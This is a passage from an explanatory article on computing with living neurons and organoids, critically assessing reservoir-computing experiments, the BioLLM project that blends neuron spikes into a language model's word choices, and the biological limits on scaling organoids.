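The readout y = n₁ + n₂ − 2n₃ gives the correct output for every row, and least squares finds exactly these weights without changing any of the neurons.

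Neuron 3 can also provide memory. Say each pulse raises its voltage by 1, the voltage halves every 10 milliseconds, and the threshold is 1.4. If B's pulse comes 10 milliseconds after A's, the voltage reaches 1.5 and the neuron fires. If it comes 20 milliseconds after, the voltage reaches only 1.25 and the neuron does not fire. The readout can therefore distinguish pulses that came close together from those further apart, even though it has no memory of its own.

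But a programmer could replace neuron 3 with one line of code that multiplies A by B. There is also a general limit on what any reservoir can contribute. If X is the thing to recognise, U the stimulation that encodes it and R the tissue's response, then

I(X; R) ≤ I(X; U)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The tissue receives nothing about X except through the stimulation, so it can't add information about X. It can only rearrange that information into a form that a simple readout can use, and it will usually lose some on the way. A good score obtained through tissue is therefore hard to interpret until someone has trained the same kind of readout on the stimulation data alone.

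### Vowels and a chaotic equation

The best-known organoid reservoir is Brainoware, which Cai and colleagues published in *Nature Electronics* in 2023. Guo, who led the work at Indiana University, writes in a conference abstract that the organoid sits between input and output layers made of ordinary silicon hardware, and that the output layer is trained.

In one task, Brainoware had to identify speakers from 240 recordings of eight men saying Japanese vowels. The review *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing* gives its accuracy after training as 78.0% (± 5.2 points). Guessing would be right about one time in eight. Another review, *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms*, gives the accuracy before training as about 51% and reports that the organoid's functional connections also changed. Brainoware may therefore not be a pure reservoir, and some of the improvement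 may have come from changes in the tissue.

The other task was to predict the Hénon map, a simple equation whose output is chaotic. In its usual form, each value follows from the previous two:

x_{t+1} = 1 − 1.4·x_t² + 0.3·x_{t−1}

This test suits a reservoir because it requires a nonlinear response (the square) and a short memory (the value one step back), both of which a reservoir should supply. Brainoware's regression score was 0.82, where 1 is perfect. An artificial network with long short-term memory, a standard design for sequences, did slightly better on the same data, according to Scimex's *Cyborg brain in a dish can do maths*.

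The equation also shows how hard a baseline without tissue can be to beat. If a program stores the last two values and squares them, a linear readout fitted by least squares can predict the map perfectly. The organoid demonstrably responds nonlinearly and has some memory, but a few lines of software provide both more accurately.

### Braille with and without organoids

In October 2026, Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier at the University of Bristol published *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, an experiment that included a baseline without tissue. They slid a soft touch sensor over each of the 26 Braille letters ten times at each of five depths, which gave 1,300 recordings. They then sent the recordings to human organoids on FinalSpark's rented platform.

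The encoder divides the sensor's surface into eight regions, one for each electrode under an organoid. For each region, it calculates the amount of activity, how long it lasted, when it peaked and how much it varied. These four features set the number, length, starting time and current of the pulses. The software then counts the spikes on each electrode over half a second, and a standard classifier, a support vector machine, predicts the letter from the eight counts. The organoids receive no feedback. New Atlas correctly reports that nobody taught the organoids Braille and that an algorithm did the classifying.

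With one organoid, accuracy ranged from 57% to 67% and averaged 61%, compared with the 4% expected from guessing. When the classifier received the counts from three organoids together, it reached 83%. The same kind of classifier reached 82% when the team gave it the pulse settings directly, without an organoid.

With 1,300 letters, a difference of one percentage point is about 13 letters, which could easily be due to chance. A single organoid lost much of the information in the pulses, and three organoids together roughly recovered it. Some of the loss was probably due to the experiment's design. The starting time of the pulses had no observable effect on the number of spikes, and the classifier received only spike counts, so it may have received little information about that feature, one of the four.

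The gain from using three organoids doesn't require much computation in the tissue either. The classifier received 24 numbers instead of eight, and random variation across the organoids' responses tends to average out. Sending each letter to the same organoid three times would show how much of the gain comes from repetition.

Liu and colleagues accept that the organoids didn't improve accuracy on clean data. They argue that the tissue made the system more robust, because it did better when they corrupted half of the channels:

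| What the classifier received | Clean | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Missing values | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike counts from three organoids | 83% | 83% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Pulse settings, no organoid | 82% | 55% | 67% | 59% | 65% |

The team added the noise to the spike counts after recording them, so the organoids never received a noisy signal and can't have filtered out any noise. The test compares how much noise affects two different lists of numbers. It may well affect spike counts less, because an organoid mixes signals from different regions of the sensor, and each electrode then carries a little information about several of them. Mixing the pulse settings at random in software could have the same effect.

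The baseline may also have been unnecessarily weak. If the classifier received the pulse settings in their raw units, starting times of up to 4,000 microseconds would have outweighed pulse numbers between 4 and 10. A fair test would corrupt the touch data once, before the encoder, then compare the two routes.

The order of the letters also matters. Presenting 1,300 letters at one a second takes about 22 minutes. If an organoid received all its As before its Bs, slow drift in its activity over that time could help the classifier tell the letters apart, even if the tissue responded to every letter the same way. Shuffling the letters would rule this out.

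### Handwritten digits

Researchers often test living reservoirs on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In *Neuro-Inspired Visual Pattern Recognition via Biological Reservoir Computing*, Ciampi, Iannello and colleagues (2026) used cultured cortical neurons and a linear readout, starting with single points and working up to these digits. A linear classifier that works directly on the pixels provides a simple baseline without neurons. It gets roughly nine out of ten digits right, so a living reservoir that scores lower with the full images has made the task harder.

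In *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026), Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues in Dresden combined a trained readout with feedback to the tissue. They shrank images of the digits 0 and 1 to 16 pixels and sent them to a culture on a rented CL1, one pixel per electrode. They trained the readout on the culture's responses without giving feedback, froze it, and then gave the culture feedback for right and wrong answers, much as in Pong.

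In the best session, accuracy rose from 91.9% without feedback to 95.6% with it. The best encoder turned brighter pixels into faster bursts of pulses, and the decoder relied on which electrodes responded first. The other four combinations of encoder and decoder did worse with feedback than without. The decoder was frozen, so it can't have caused the rise, and adaptation in the culture is a possible explanation. But the successful combination had 55 sessions, in many variants, while the other four had 13 in total, so it had far more chances to produce a good result. Schottlender and colleagues warn that the sessions were unevenly divided and that all the results come from one culture.

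The paper reports no score for a classifier without tissue. Such a classifier would probably score high, because a handwritten 0 is usually dark in the middle and a 1 is bright there, so checking the central pixels would separate most of them. With four digits instead of two, the culture's accuracy fell to 50.6%, compared with 25% for guessing. The paper suggests that the culture may not produce enough distinct responses for harder tasks, at least with these methods.

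### Rat neurons that produce a sine wave

Sono, Yamamoto and colleagues at Tohoku University and Future University Hakodate in Japan gave neurons a task in which the system has to keep producing a signal by itself, rather than label an input as a classifier does. They published the results in *PNAS* in March 2026, in *Online supervised learning of temporal patterns in biological neural networks*.

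About three times a second, software smooths the spikes from a culture of rat neurons, computes a weighted sum and sends the result back to the neurons as stimulation. Training changes only the weights in this sum, the readout, so that its output matches a target waveform, such as a sine wave that repeats every 30 seconds. The strength of the feedback is fixed. Because the output returns as input, the loop can sustain a rhythm much slower than the neurons' response to any one pulse.

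The training method, FORCE learning, updates the weights while the system runs. If e is the output minus the target at that moment, then

w_new = w − e·P·n

where n is the list of smoothed spike counts and P is a running estimate of (NᵀN)⁻¹, the matrix from the least-squares formula. According to *A Survey on Reservoir Computing and its Interdisciplinary Applications* (2023), the error stays small from the start. This matters in a loop, because the network then receives nearly correct feedback during training, close to what it should receive later when it runs alone.

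The team also controlled how the neurons connected, because neurons left alone in a dish connect densely and fire together. If every neuron fires in the same way, the readout gets no more information from a thousand spike counts than from one. The team grew the cells in 128 small wells joined by narrow channels, with about 15 neurons in each well and nearly 1,900 in total. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers train living rat neurons to perform real-time AI computations* reports that this lowered the average correlation between neurons from 0.45 to about 0.11.

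The shaped networks learned triangle waves, square waves and sine waves that repeated every 4, 10 or 30 seconds. They also followed the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic path through three dimensions, with a correlation above 0.8 in each dimension. The unshaped networks learned none of the targets.

That failure is the best evidence so far that living tissue contributes something in reservoir computing. Both kinds of network had the same training method, so if the readout could produce the waves by itself, it should have succeeded with both. The activity of the shaped tissue evidently contained something useful that the synchronised activity lacked. But the comparison doesn't show that neurons produce these waves better than software does, and artificial reservoirs have long produced similar waveforms.

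The performance is also less stable than the list of waveforms suggests. The correlation of 0.8 comes from the learning phase, when the software was still correcting the weights. After training stopped, the error grew in 99% of trials, according to Tom's Hardware. Tohoku University's *Living Brain Cells Enable Machine Learning Computations* (2026) says that the networks can keep producing the signal alone "under suitable conditions" and lists better stability after training as a goal. Some divergence from a chaotic target is unavoidable because tiny errors grow quickly, but this does not explain divergence from a sine wave.

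It isn't clear what kind of wiring works best. In the simulations in *Reservoir computing in simulated neuronal cultures*, networks divided into modules had longer memory and coped better with noise than uniform ones. In the Japanese experiment, however, a plain grid of wells beat a hierarchy of modules on every waveform, perhaps because its denser connections made the neurons fire more. Natural wiring isn't necessarily better either. Nichele (2026), in *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework*, built artificial reservoirs from maps of a worm's nervous system, and versions with randomised connections often did better. A living reservoir should therefore also be compared with a second baseline, a random software network of the same size.

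### Mario Kart on the CL1

Sasitharan Balasubramaniam's laboratory at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln uses the CL1 as a reservoir and has trained it to play the racing game Mario Kart, according to the newspaper Yeni Akit. The newspaper also describes a preprint, posted on bioRxiv in September 2026, in which the group reports that the CL1 can process information nonlinearly and has short-term memory, the two properties a reservoir needs. Yeni Akit does not attribute the Mario Kart training to the preprint. A follow-up, in which the system could still play after training on other tasks, is unpublished.

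Samitha Somathilaka, a researcher in the laboratory, says that training the neurons to do the whole task could take days, while the reservoir method takes minutes. The reservoir method is faster because it only requires fitting a readout, which is quick whether the reservoir is living or simulated.

In this kind of system, the cells turn the encoded state of the game into patterns of spikes, and the trained readout turns those patterns into driving commands. How much the cells contribute to the driving depends on what information the encoder provides. If it provides the road's position relative to the kart, most of the steering is a linear problem (turn left when the road is to the left), and a readout connected directly to the encoder might drive just as well without the cells. Yeni Akit gives no score for that setup, so the cells' contribution is unknown.

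The follow-up may provide evidence that the tissue is stable rather than that it has memory. The readout's weights for Mario Kart are numbers in a computer. If the group saves them, trains a new set for another task and later reloads the old ones, the system will play again as long as the neurons still respond to the game much as they did before. That result would show that the other training had changed the tissue very little. A reservoir works best when the tissue stays the same, unlike experiments such as Pong, which need it to change.

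Such stability would still be useful, because living cultures drift. In later sessions of the Dresden experiment, activity became concentrated in one part of the chip and accuracy fell, even after the team tried to compensate. *Computing with Living Neurons* (Kim, Dou and colleagues, 2026) also discusses variation between samples and their short lifespans as limits on living reservoirs. Each new culture generally needs its own readout, because its neurons are connected differently. Refitting takes only minutes, but someone has to notice when the old readout has stopped working.

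## Could living neurons run a large language model?

Running a large language model on living neurons could mean three things. Tissue could execute an existing model, with synapses standing in for the model's stored numbers, but someone would have to set hundreds of millions of synapses to chosen values. Tissue could learn language itself, as a child's brain does, but this would require a training method that doesn't yet exist. Or a culture could serve as one component of a model that otherwise runs on silicon. Only the third has been done. In 2026 an independent developer let a culture on a rented CL1 influence which words a small language model chose, though nobody has shown that the neurons improved the choice.

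### What a language model computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token over and over. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies them by large tables of stored numbers, called weights, and applies some simple nonlinear steps. Certain layers also mix information between positions in the text, so that "it" can pick up information from the noun it refers to. At the end, each token i in the vocabulary has a score z_i, and the program converts the scores into probabilities:

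p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, and raising it makes the output more varied. The program usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. A standard model with 350 million weights does roughly 350 million multiplications per token.

### One word's route through a CL1

The developer, known as 4R7I5T on the code-sharing site GitHub, calls the project BioLLM. According to Hashtag World's *Living Neurons Meet Large Language Models* (2026), the CL1 cost $300 a week to rent. The developer describes the design in a HackerNoon article. Most of the numbers come from 4R7I5T's *BioLLM SmolLM2-360M Distill*, the notes published with a later model.

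To continue the text "On holiday I would like to visit a", a language model called LFM2-350M scores the 65,536 tokens in its vocabulary, doing all its multiplications on the developer's own computer. A program called SpatialEncoder turns the candidate tokens into a pattern of electrical pulses, which the CL1 delivers to the neurons at 4 to 40 pulses a second. The neurons respond with spikes, which the device picked up on 18 of its 59 usable channels. A second program, the decoder, turns the spikes into another set of probabilities for the same candidates and blends them with the language model's to determine the next token.

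The numbers below are invented, and they assume that the neurons get a fifth of the weight in the blend.

| Candidate | Language model | Spikes | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| beach | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| city | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| cove | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

The spikes strongly favour "cove", but "beach" is still the most likely word. "Cove" could become the most likely if the spikes were given more weight. But the culture can't add a word to the list, because its spikes can only favour tokens the language model has already proposed.

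Silicon also did nearly everything else. The grammar and the facts came from LFM2's weights, and software determined what each pulse pattern stood for and how to read the response. The neurons received only pulses that stood for candidate words, not the sentence itself. This matters for interpreting the output that made the project famous, in which the system wrote about feeling isolated. On HackerNoon, the developer explains such text as a language model completing patterns from its training data, which is surely right.

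Some press reports credit Cortical Labs with a customer's work. The company supplied the cells and the machine for BioLLM, but a customer made it. As Hashtag World correctly notes, that customer disclaims any affiliation with the company. RoboHorizon's *Cortical Labs Plugs Human Brain Cells Into an LLM* (2026) attributes the work to Cortical Labs in its headline. Blaze Media's *Living human brain cells are training a chatbot* (2026) describes the chatbot as Cortical Labs' own and the narrator of a demonstration video as a company representative. If the video shows BioLLM, which seems likely, Blaze Media mistook the customer for the supplier. The chatbot in the video was asked where it would like to go on holiday and recommended a cove in the Maldives that doesn't exist, a kind of mistake that small language models also make without neurons.

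### Would random numbers have done as well?

Language models already use random numbers to choose words, so their text will stay fluent when a device unpredictably nudges the probabilities, whether or not the device contributes anything. The developer replies that the culture's activity is far more structured than noise. In support, the HackerNoon article reports that neural responses were more coherent with the project's encoding than in control conditions in seven of eight statistical tests, and that another culture came to respond differently to orderly and random pulse patterns.

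Those tests examine the spikes, but they don't show whether the spikes help choose the right word. A culture could respond in a highly organised way to the pulses for "beach" and "cove" even if its response had nothing to do with which word fits the sentence. The developer doesn't report any run that used random numbers instead of the spikes to choose words.

Such a test would take few resources. Language models are usually measured by their average loss on real text, where the loss for each token is −ln p and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If blending in the spikes lowers the loss on text the system hasn't seen before, the neurons are contributing useful information. If they contribute only noise, the loss should go up. Suppose the model gives the correct word, "beach", a probability of 0.60, and the spikes favour each of the three candidates equally on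 average. The blend then gives "beach" about 0.55, and the loss rises from 0.51 to 0.60. As with Doom, the best control would be to shuffle the culture's own spikes, here between tokens.

The training run gives little reason to expect a benefit. It lasted 622 seconds and covered 200 tokens, about three seconds each. It used PPO, the algorithm from the Doom demonstration, so any adaptation could again have happened in the software. 4R7I5T lists an accuracy of 99%, or 198 out of 200, without defining what counted as correct. If "correct" meant matching the language model's top-ranked token, the neurons changed only two of the 200 tokens. Otherwise, the figure can't be interpreted without a score for the language model alone.

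The developer then tried to transfer the result to a second model, SmolLM2-360M, which anyone can download and run without neurons. This was done by distillation, in which one model is trained to imitate another's output probabilities. Of 100 recorded samples, the developer kept the 60 in which the culture's activity was most coordinated, without selecting for good word choices, and used them to adjust 819,200 added parameters, or 0.23% of the total. The training loss was 16.50 in the first pass through the data, 16.33 in the second and 16.65 in the third. According to the notes, the loss was high because the two models divide text into different tokens. That may explain the high values, but it doesn't explain why the loss failed to fall over the three passes.

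So there is no visible support for the claim on HackerNoon that the downloadable model's weights carry the biological signal. The notes describe the model only as a proof of concept for the pipeline. The marketing has since made stronger claims. A company listing on Intel's website promotes BioLLM as AI trained on neural cultures "to understand human language down to the neuron", and its flagship product is a tool for writing code. The developer has also released a much larger adapter, for a 27-billion-parameter model. FriendliAI's hosting page for it, *BioLLM-27B-v1*, lists the base model and input types but includes nothing about what any neurons contributed.

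### Software derived from neurons

The Biological Computing Co., a San Francisco startup founded by the neurosurgeons Alex Ksendzovsky and Jon Pomeraniec, also connects living neurons with modern AI but doesn't run AI models on them. The company grows neurons on electrode chips, sends them images or video as pulses and models their responses mathematically. It then writes software based on those responses and adds it to ordinary AI models. *Brain-Derived Computing Zeros in on AI Software* reports that the chips "are not used for computing". Ksendzovsky estimates that AI models are five to ten years away from using live neural responses as they run, according to GamesBeat's *How The Biological Computing Co. will speed AI processing*.

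The most technical account is *Evolving How We Compute*, an event page from the Stanford student group BASES that summarises four of the company's technical posts. The neurons serve as an untrained reservoir. In one result, an adapter derived from neurons improved a program that compresses and rebuilds images by 27%, and did better than random artificial reservoirs with the same number of parameters. This is the right kind of comparison, and few living reservoirs have been tested this way. But the summary doesn't give the number of cultures or the variation between them.

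The company's claims about video vary. Ksendzovsky told GamesBeat that it can double the length of video that a leading model generates, and told Yoshida that it had generated five to ten times more. He may have had different models or tests in mind. According to the BASES summary, none of the four posts concerns language. If the adapters work as described, cultured neurons can be a useful source of ideas for software, but the finished product does not run on neurons.

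### Loading a finished model into synapses

Taken literally, the question is whether living neurons could run an existing model. This is possible in principle, but no one can wire a culture with the control it would require. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that networks of idealised neurons can carry out logical operations. Someone who could connect living neurons at will, with enough spares to correct their errors, could build a computer from them and run any program on it, very slowly.

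A more natural approach would use each synapse as one weight. The weights would first have to get onto the chip. Suppose each of the CL1's 59 electrodes could deliver one bit every 10 milliseconds, by either sending a pulse or not. That makes 59 × 100 = 5,900 bits a second. A model with a trillion weights, stored at four bits each, has four trillion bits, so sending them would take

4 × 10¹² / 5,900 ≈ 6.8 × 10⁸ seconds

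or about 21 years, for cells that the company expects to last six months.

This is the easiest of the problems to solve. Sending the weights of a 350-million-parameter model would take less than three days. The Biological Computing Co.'s chips have 4,096 electrodes, according to GamesBeat, and at the same rate per electrode they could receive the trillion weights in about 113 days. More electrodes would shorten this further.

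Delivering bits to an electrode doesn't set a synapse, however. A pulse affects many nearby cells. To change one connection by spike timing, an experimenter would have to control when its two neurons fire without doing the same to their neighbours. With 59 electrodes, there are 59 × 58 = 3,422 ways to stimulate at one electrode and then at another. If each of 200,000 neurons has about 1,000 synapses, the culture has 200 million synapses, or about 58,000 per pairing of electrodes. Light would be far more precise, since it can trigger individually chosen neurons if a lab has altered their genes to respond to it. Even then, each neuron takes part in many connections, and pairing pulses strengthens or weakens a synapse without setting it to a chosen value.

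Synapses are also restricted in the values they can take. A unit in a language model can have any mix of positive and negative outgoing weights, but a typical cortical neuron either excites all the cells it contacts or inhibits them all, so a faithful copy of the model would need extra neurons to reproduce the mix of signs.

To run a language model, the tissue would also have to multiply numbers consistently. But a spike arriving at a synapse often fails to release any chemical, and a neuron's firing varies from one trial to the next. If a firing rate represents a number and the spikes arrive at random, a count of N spikes is typically off by about √N, a relative error of 1/√N. Reducing the error to one part in 16, roughly the precision of a four-bit number, takes 256 spikes, which a neuron firing 40 times a second needs 6.4 seconds to produce. A language model does dozens of these multiplications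 one after another, so a single word would take minutes. Averaging over 256 neurons would cut each step to a fraction of a second but require 256 times as much tissue.

A language model can work with imprecise weights. BioLLM's LFM2 ran with its weights rounded to about four bits. But those weights stayed fixed, whereas synapses change with use and also drift on their own. Every sentence the tissue processed would alter the model slightly, and there would be no practical way to check 200 million synapses and restore them.

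### Why a brain's ability doesn't carry over to a dish

A culture that learned language wouldn't need anyone to set its synapses. Human brains show that neurons can learn language, but not that any collection of neurons can. A chimpanzee's cortex has billions of neurons of much the same kinds as ours, yet no chimpanzee has learned to hold a conversation. The difference must lie in the amount of tissue, how development wires it and how the animal learns, and a culture in a dish has almost none of that tissue, wiring or learning.

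A child's brain starts with specialised regions, long-range connections between them, and chemical systems that signal reward and surprise. The child also has ears, eyes and a body that connect words with things, and people to talk with. A flat culture grown from separated cells lacks most of this, and putting more cultures in a rack doesn't supply it. The rack in Singapore contains about 16 million neurons in 20 machines, according to IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026), but they are in 20 separate dishes connected by electronics.

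The tasks living tissue has managed so far are a long way from language. Zhou and colleagues' cultures only had to steer towards food. In the Bristol work, software identified single Braille letters, so the New Atlas headline that lab-grown brains can read Braille overstates the result. The organoids had no access to words or their meanings.

### The missing training method

Programmers train a language model by gradient descent. For each token of real text, the program calculates the loss L = −ln p, and then changes every weight w slightly in the direction that lowers it:

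w_new = w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the network, so each of a billion weights gets its own correction. Training repeats this thousands of times.

Tissue has no such backward sweep that an experimenter can use. *Beyond Silicon* (Fischer, Ay and colleagues, 2026), a survey of computing in physical materials from optical circuits to living cells, sorts the alternatives into a few groups. One is to train a software copy of the device and transfer the weights, which is difficult in a culture because it requires setting synapses. Even in devices whose weights can be set, small differences between the copy and the device can spoil the result. Another is reservoir computing, which avoids training the tissue. The remaining options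 are learning rules that work inside the material, and searches that try changes and keep those that help.

A culture's feedback is closest to the last of these. After each action it gets a few pulses, which amount to a single message of success or failure for the whole dish. A bit of algebra shows how little that is. Suppose a network has N connections, and g_1 to g_N are the slopes that backpropagation would have calculated. Each connection changes at random by a small amount ε, up or down, with s_1 to s_N recording the directions as +1 or −1. The loss changes by about

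ΔL ≈ ε · (g_1·s_1 + g_2·s_2 + … + g_N·s_N)

To estimate the first slope, multiply ΔL by s_1 and divide by ε. Since s_1 times itself is 1, the result is

g_1 + s_1 · (g_2·s_2 + … + g_N·s_N)

The first term is the slope we want. The other terms are noise from the other connections, and if the slopes are of similar size, the noise is about √N times larger than the signal. It takes an average over about N trials to bring the noise down to the size of the signal. With 200 million synapses and three seconds a trial, one rough correction would take around 19 years. A learner can make progress with worse estimates than this, and the time falls if most of the synapses have little effect. But each synapse would also have to keep some trace of its last change until the feedback arrived, and no one has shown that a culture can do this on such a scale.

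Brains evidently overcome the problem, probably without backpropagation. *Simulated Language Acquisition in a Biologically Realistic Model of the Brain* (2025) describes a computer model that learns some basic language without it. The model consists of several brain areas, each with n neurons. At every step, only the k neurons in each area that receive the strongest input fire, where k is typically about √n, and connections between neurons that fire in succession get stronger. Living neurons might plausibly follow these rules. However, the researchers chose the areas, the fibres between them and which areas inhibit one another, and a culture has no such layout. The model is also only a simulation, and its language is far simpler than a chatbot's.

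Geoffrey Hinton proposed another substitute for backpropagation in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022). Each layer of a network receives real and fake examples in turn, and adjusts its own weights so that the sum of its squared activities is high for the real ones and low for the fake ones. No error signal has to travel backwards. The only feedback each layer needs is whether the example is real or fake, and a culture in a dish could receive that as a single signal. On small tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, Hinton found that the method was somewhat slower than backpropagation and generalised a little less well. To use it in a culture, an experimenter would need a reliable way to strengthen active synapses during real examples and weaken them during fake ones. Processing language would still be a long way off, but the method makes it harder to argue that learning without backpropagation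 is hopeless.

### How much text could a culture take in?

Large language models train on trillions of tokens. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 65,536 takes 16 bits, so at 5,900 bits a second the CL1's electrodes could deliver about 370 tokens a second. Ten trillion tokens would take about 860 years at that rate, and it is doubtful that the tissue could make use of pulses arriving that fast. At BioLLM's actual pace of about three seconds a token, the same number of tokens would take nearly a million years.

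A child needs far less, perhaps tens of millions of words. Counting one token per word, the electrodes could deliver 50 million words in under two days at the theoretical rate, but BioLLM would need almost five years. 4R7I5T's safety rules also require two hours of rest for every four hours of stimulation. On that schedule, a culture would receive about 3.4 million tokens in six months at BioLLM's rate, or about two dozen novels.

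So a culture couldn't learn from text the way silicon models do. With a somewhat faster interface, it could receive as many words as a child hears, and that might be enough if the tissue learned as efficiently as a child's brain. But most of the words a small child hears come with a face, a tone of voice and something to look at. A stream of token numbers leaves these out, so the electrodes would have to carry them too.

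### Mortal computation

Even if someone solved the training problem and grew a culture that could talk, what it had learned couldn't be copied directly into another culture, the way a silicon model's weights can be copied to another machine. Hinton calls this "mortal computation" in the same 2022 paper.

Ordinary computers keep software separate from hardware. The weights of a language model are a list of numbers that do the same job on any suitable chip. If a chip burns out, a company can load the weights onto another, and in this sense the computation is immortal. The company can also run thousands of copies at once, train them on different text and combine what they learn. Both require engineers to build chips that behave identically, which takes energy.

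Hinton suggested giving up that guarantee to save energy. In what he called mortal computation, each piece of analogue hardware has its own quirks, and the learning procedure finds settings that suit that piece. The hardware can then be cheap and irregular. But the settings depend on properties that no other piece shares and that nobody has measured, so they are useless on other hardware, and what was learned is lost when the original piece fails.

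A neuron culture fits this description even better than the analogue electronics Hinton mostly had in mind. There is no practical way to read out all its synapses, and the readings would be useless in a second culture anyway, because its neurons and connections would be different. A company with a thousand cultures that could each produce language would have to train every one separately, and start again whenever one died.

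Hinton proposes distillation, the procedure BioLLM used, as a way around this problem. The new hardware learns to give the same outputs as the old for the same inputs, rather than copying its settings. These outputs include the probabilities the old hardware gave to wrong answers, which provide more information than the right answer alone. Distillation transfers the skill approximately, and it works between quite different materials, such as from tissue to a chip. But it takes many examples, and a culture that produces one token every three seconds would generate them very slowly. The receiving hardware also has to be trainable. A silicon model is, so knowledge could be transferred to it from tissue, but transferring knowledge to a fresh culture would require the training method that is still missing.

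In the Pong and pole-balancing experiments, the tissue seemed to lose its training long before it died.

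## Would larger living computers last, and would they save energy?

A CL1 culture has 200,000 neurons, a tiny fraction of the 86 billion in a human brain, so a living computer that did anything like a brain's work would presumably have to be far bigger. In *Organoid intelligence (OI)*, Smirnova, Caffo and colleagues (2023) propose scaling up by growing organoids of about 10 million cells, feeding them through fine channels, wrapping them in electrodes, connecting them to sensors and to each other, and training them with feedback. The group, which is led from Johns Hopkins University and includes Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs, expects such systems to make decisions faster than today's computers and to use less energy.

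The group's own organoids were less than half a millimetre across and had fewer than 100,000 cells. Smirnova and colleagues estimated that one such organoid could in theory store 800 megabytes, apparently by dividing an estimate for the whole brain by three million. That assumes a small ball of immature cells stores information as efficiently as a working brain, which nobody has shown.

### Why the middle of an organoid dies

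Most brain organoids have no blood vessels, so oxygen and nutrients have to seep in from the surrounding fluid, and the outer cells use them up on the way. According to Smirnova and colleagues, they reach about 300 micrometres (0.3 millimetres) into the tissue on average, and cells deeper than that starve.

A short calculation gives nearly the same figure. In a ball of tissue that uses oxygen evenly throughout, the centre runs out when the radius reaches

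R = √(6 · D · C / q)

where D measures how fast oxygen diffuses, C is its concentration in the fluid and q is the rate at which the tissue uses it. For fluid exposed to air, D is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ square metres a second and C about 0.2 moles per cubic metre. An adult brain uses about 0.026 moles per cubic metre each second. With these values, R comes to 0.3 millimetres. Immature tissue probably needs less oxygen, so the real limit may be somewhat larger. The review *Emerging Regenerative Medicine for Spinal Cord Injury* gives a similar range, with oxygen shortages in the core of organoids more than 0.4 to 0.6 millimetres in diameter.

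Because R grows only with the square root of C, the limit is hard to raise. Replacing air with pure oxygen would increase C about fivefold but R only 2.2-fold, and too much oxygen harms cells.

Organoids can grow to several millimetres wide, but their cores die. If only the outer 0.3 millimetres survives, the living part makes up 39% of an organoid 4 millimetres wide and 17% of one a centimetre wide. The 10-million-cell organoid in the Johns Hopkins plan would be about 2.3 millimetres across if it were as dense as the smaller ones, so oxygen wouldn't reach most of its depth. Labs can slice organoids to let oxygen in, but slicing damages the three-dimensional structure that makes them worth growing, as *Next‐Generation Strategies for Neural Repair and Regeneration* points out.

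### Blood vessels, pumps and joined organoids

Bioengineers have tried several ways to give organoids a blood supply. One is to alter some of the stem cells so that they form vessel-like networks as the organoid grows. This reduced the oxygen shortage and kept more cells alive, but according to *Emerging Regenerative Medicine for Spinal Cord Injury*, the networks form at random and nobody has yet reliably connected them to an outside pump. Another method grows vessels into the organoid from a chip. *Human in vitro models of neurovasculature* describes one such experiment, in which the vessels penetrated only about 40 micrometres, a depth that oxygen reaches without them.

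*Application and prospects of organoid-on-a-chip in research on the intestinal mucosal barrier* reports that a model with fluid flowing through its vessels reduced cell death in the core of brain organoids and kept them viable for more than 40 days. This is encouraging, but the period is short compared with the years that organoids without vessels can live. The Week's *Growing a brain in the lab* describes organoids whose vessels formed hollow tubes like real blood vessels, which earlier attempts had not achieved. Madeline Lancaster, who first developed brain organoids, called this a major step but said that truly functional vessels were still a long way off.

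For now, a living animal provides a better blood supply than any chip. Human organoids transplanted into animal brains can draw on the host's blood vessels and have survived for years, according to *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), the report of the Asilomar Conference, a meeting of scientists, ethicists and lawyers in California in November 2025. Such transplants help medical research, but they would be an odd way to build a computer.

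Instead of growing one large organoid, researchers can join several small ones into an assembloid. Each part keeps its own surface for taking up oxygen, at least until the parts fuse. Most assembloids connect two to four kinds of organoid. In one from Sergiu Pașca's laboratory at Stanford, sensory neurons responded to the molecule that makes chillies hot, and the signal travelled through organoids for four regions of the pain pathway. Today's organoids have one to two million neurons, according to the Asilomar report. SciTechDaily's *This Tiny Brain Grown in a Lab Could Revolutionize Mental Health Research* (2025) describes a fused organoid from Johns Hopkins that has 6 to 7 million and combines tissue from several brain regions with primitive blood vessels. The 10-million-cell goal therefore looks attainable, though it is less than a thousandth of the number of cells in a human brain.

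Researchers can also link organoids with wires. Zimmer (2025) reports in The New York Times that Feng Guo's group at Indiana University, which built Brainoware, now houses half a dozen linked organoids in a phone-sized device and hopes to link hundreds. This avoids the oxygen problem, but the organoids can exchange only the signals that their electrodes pick up and deliver.

### Electrodes that reach around and inside

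Most systems still use flat electrode arrays, which touch only the underside of an organoid, so several groups have built electrodes that surround it. *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing* describes a polymer sheet that folds into a shell when exposed to ultraviolet light, and hinged flat probes that a tool can bend upright in under five minutes.

Shells suit today's organoids fairly well, because the living cells are near the surface. If blood vessels kept the core alive, more living tissue would be beyond a shell's reach, and researchers would have to insert probes. Smirnova and colleagues estimated what one existing probe could do. It has four needle-like shanks and was developed for recording from rats and mice. In an organoid a millimetre wide, about 500 of its electrodes would touch tissue, and it could record from 384 at a time. It would displace about 1.5% of the organoid's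 volume and come within range of about 14% of the cells.

However, these probes don't record every cell within range. In rodents, they typically pick up 200 to 600 cells, while an organoid of that size could have several hundred thousand. The probes also can't stimulate cells, and the group considers stimulating chosen cells harder than recording from them.

### Six months, a hundred days or seven years

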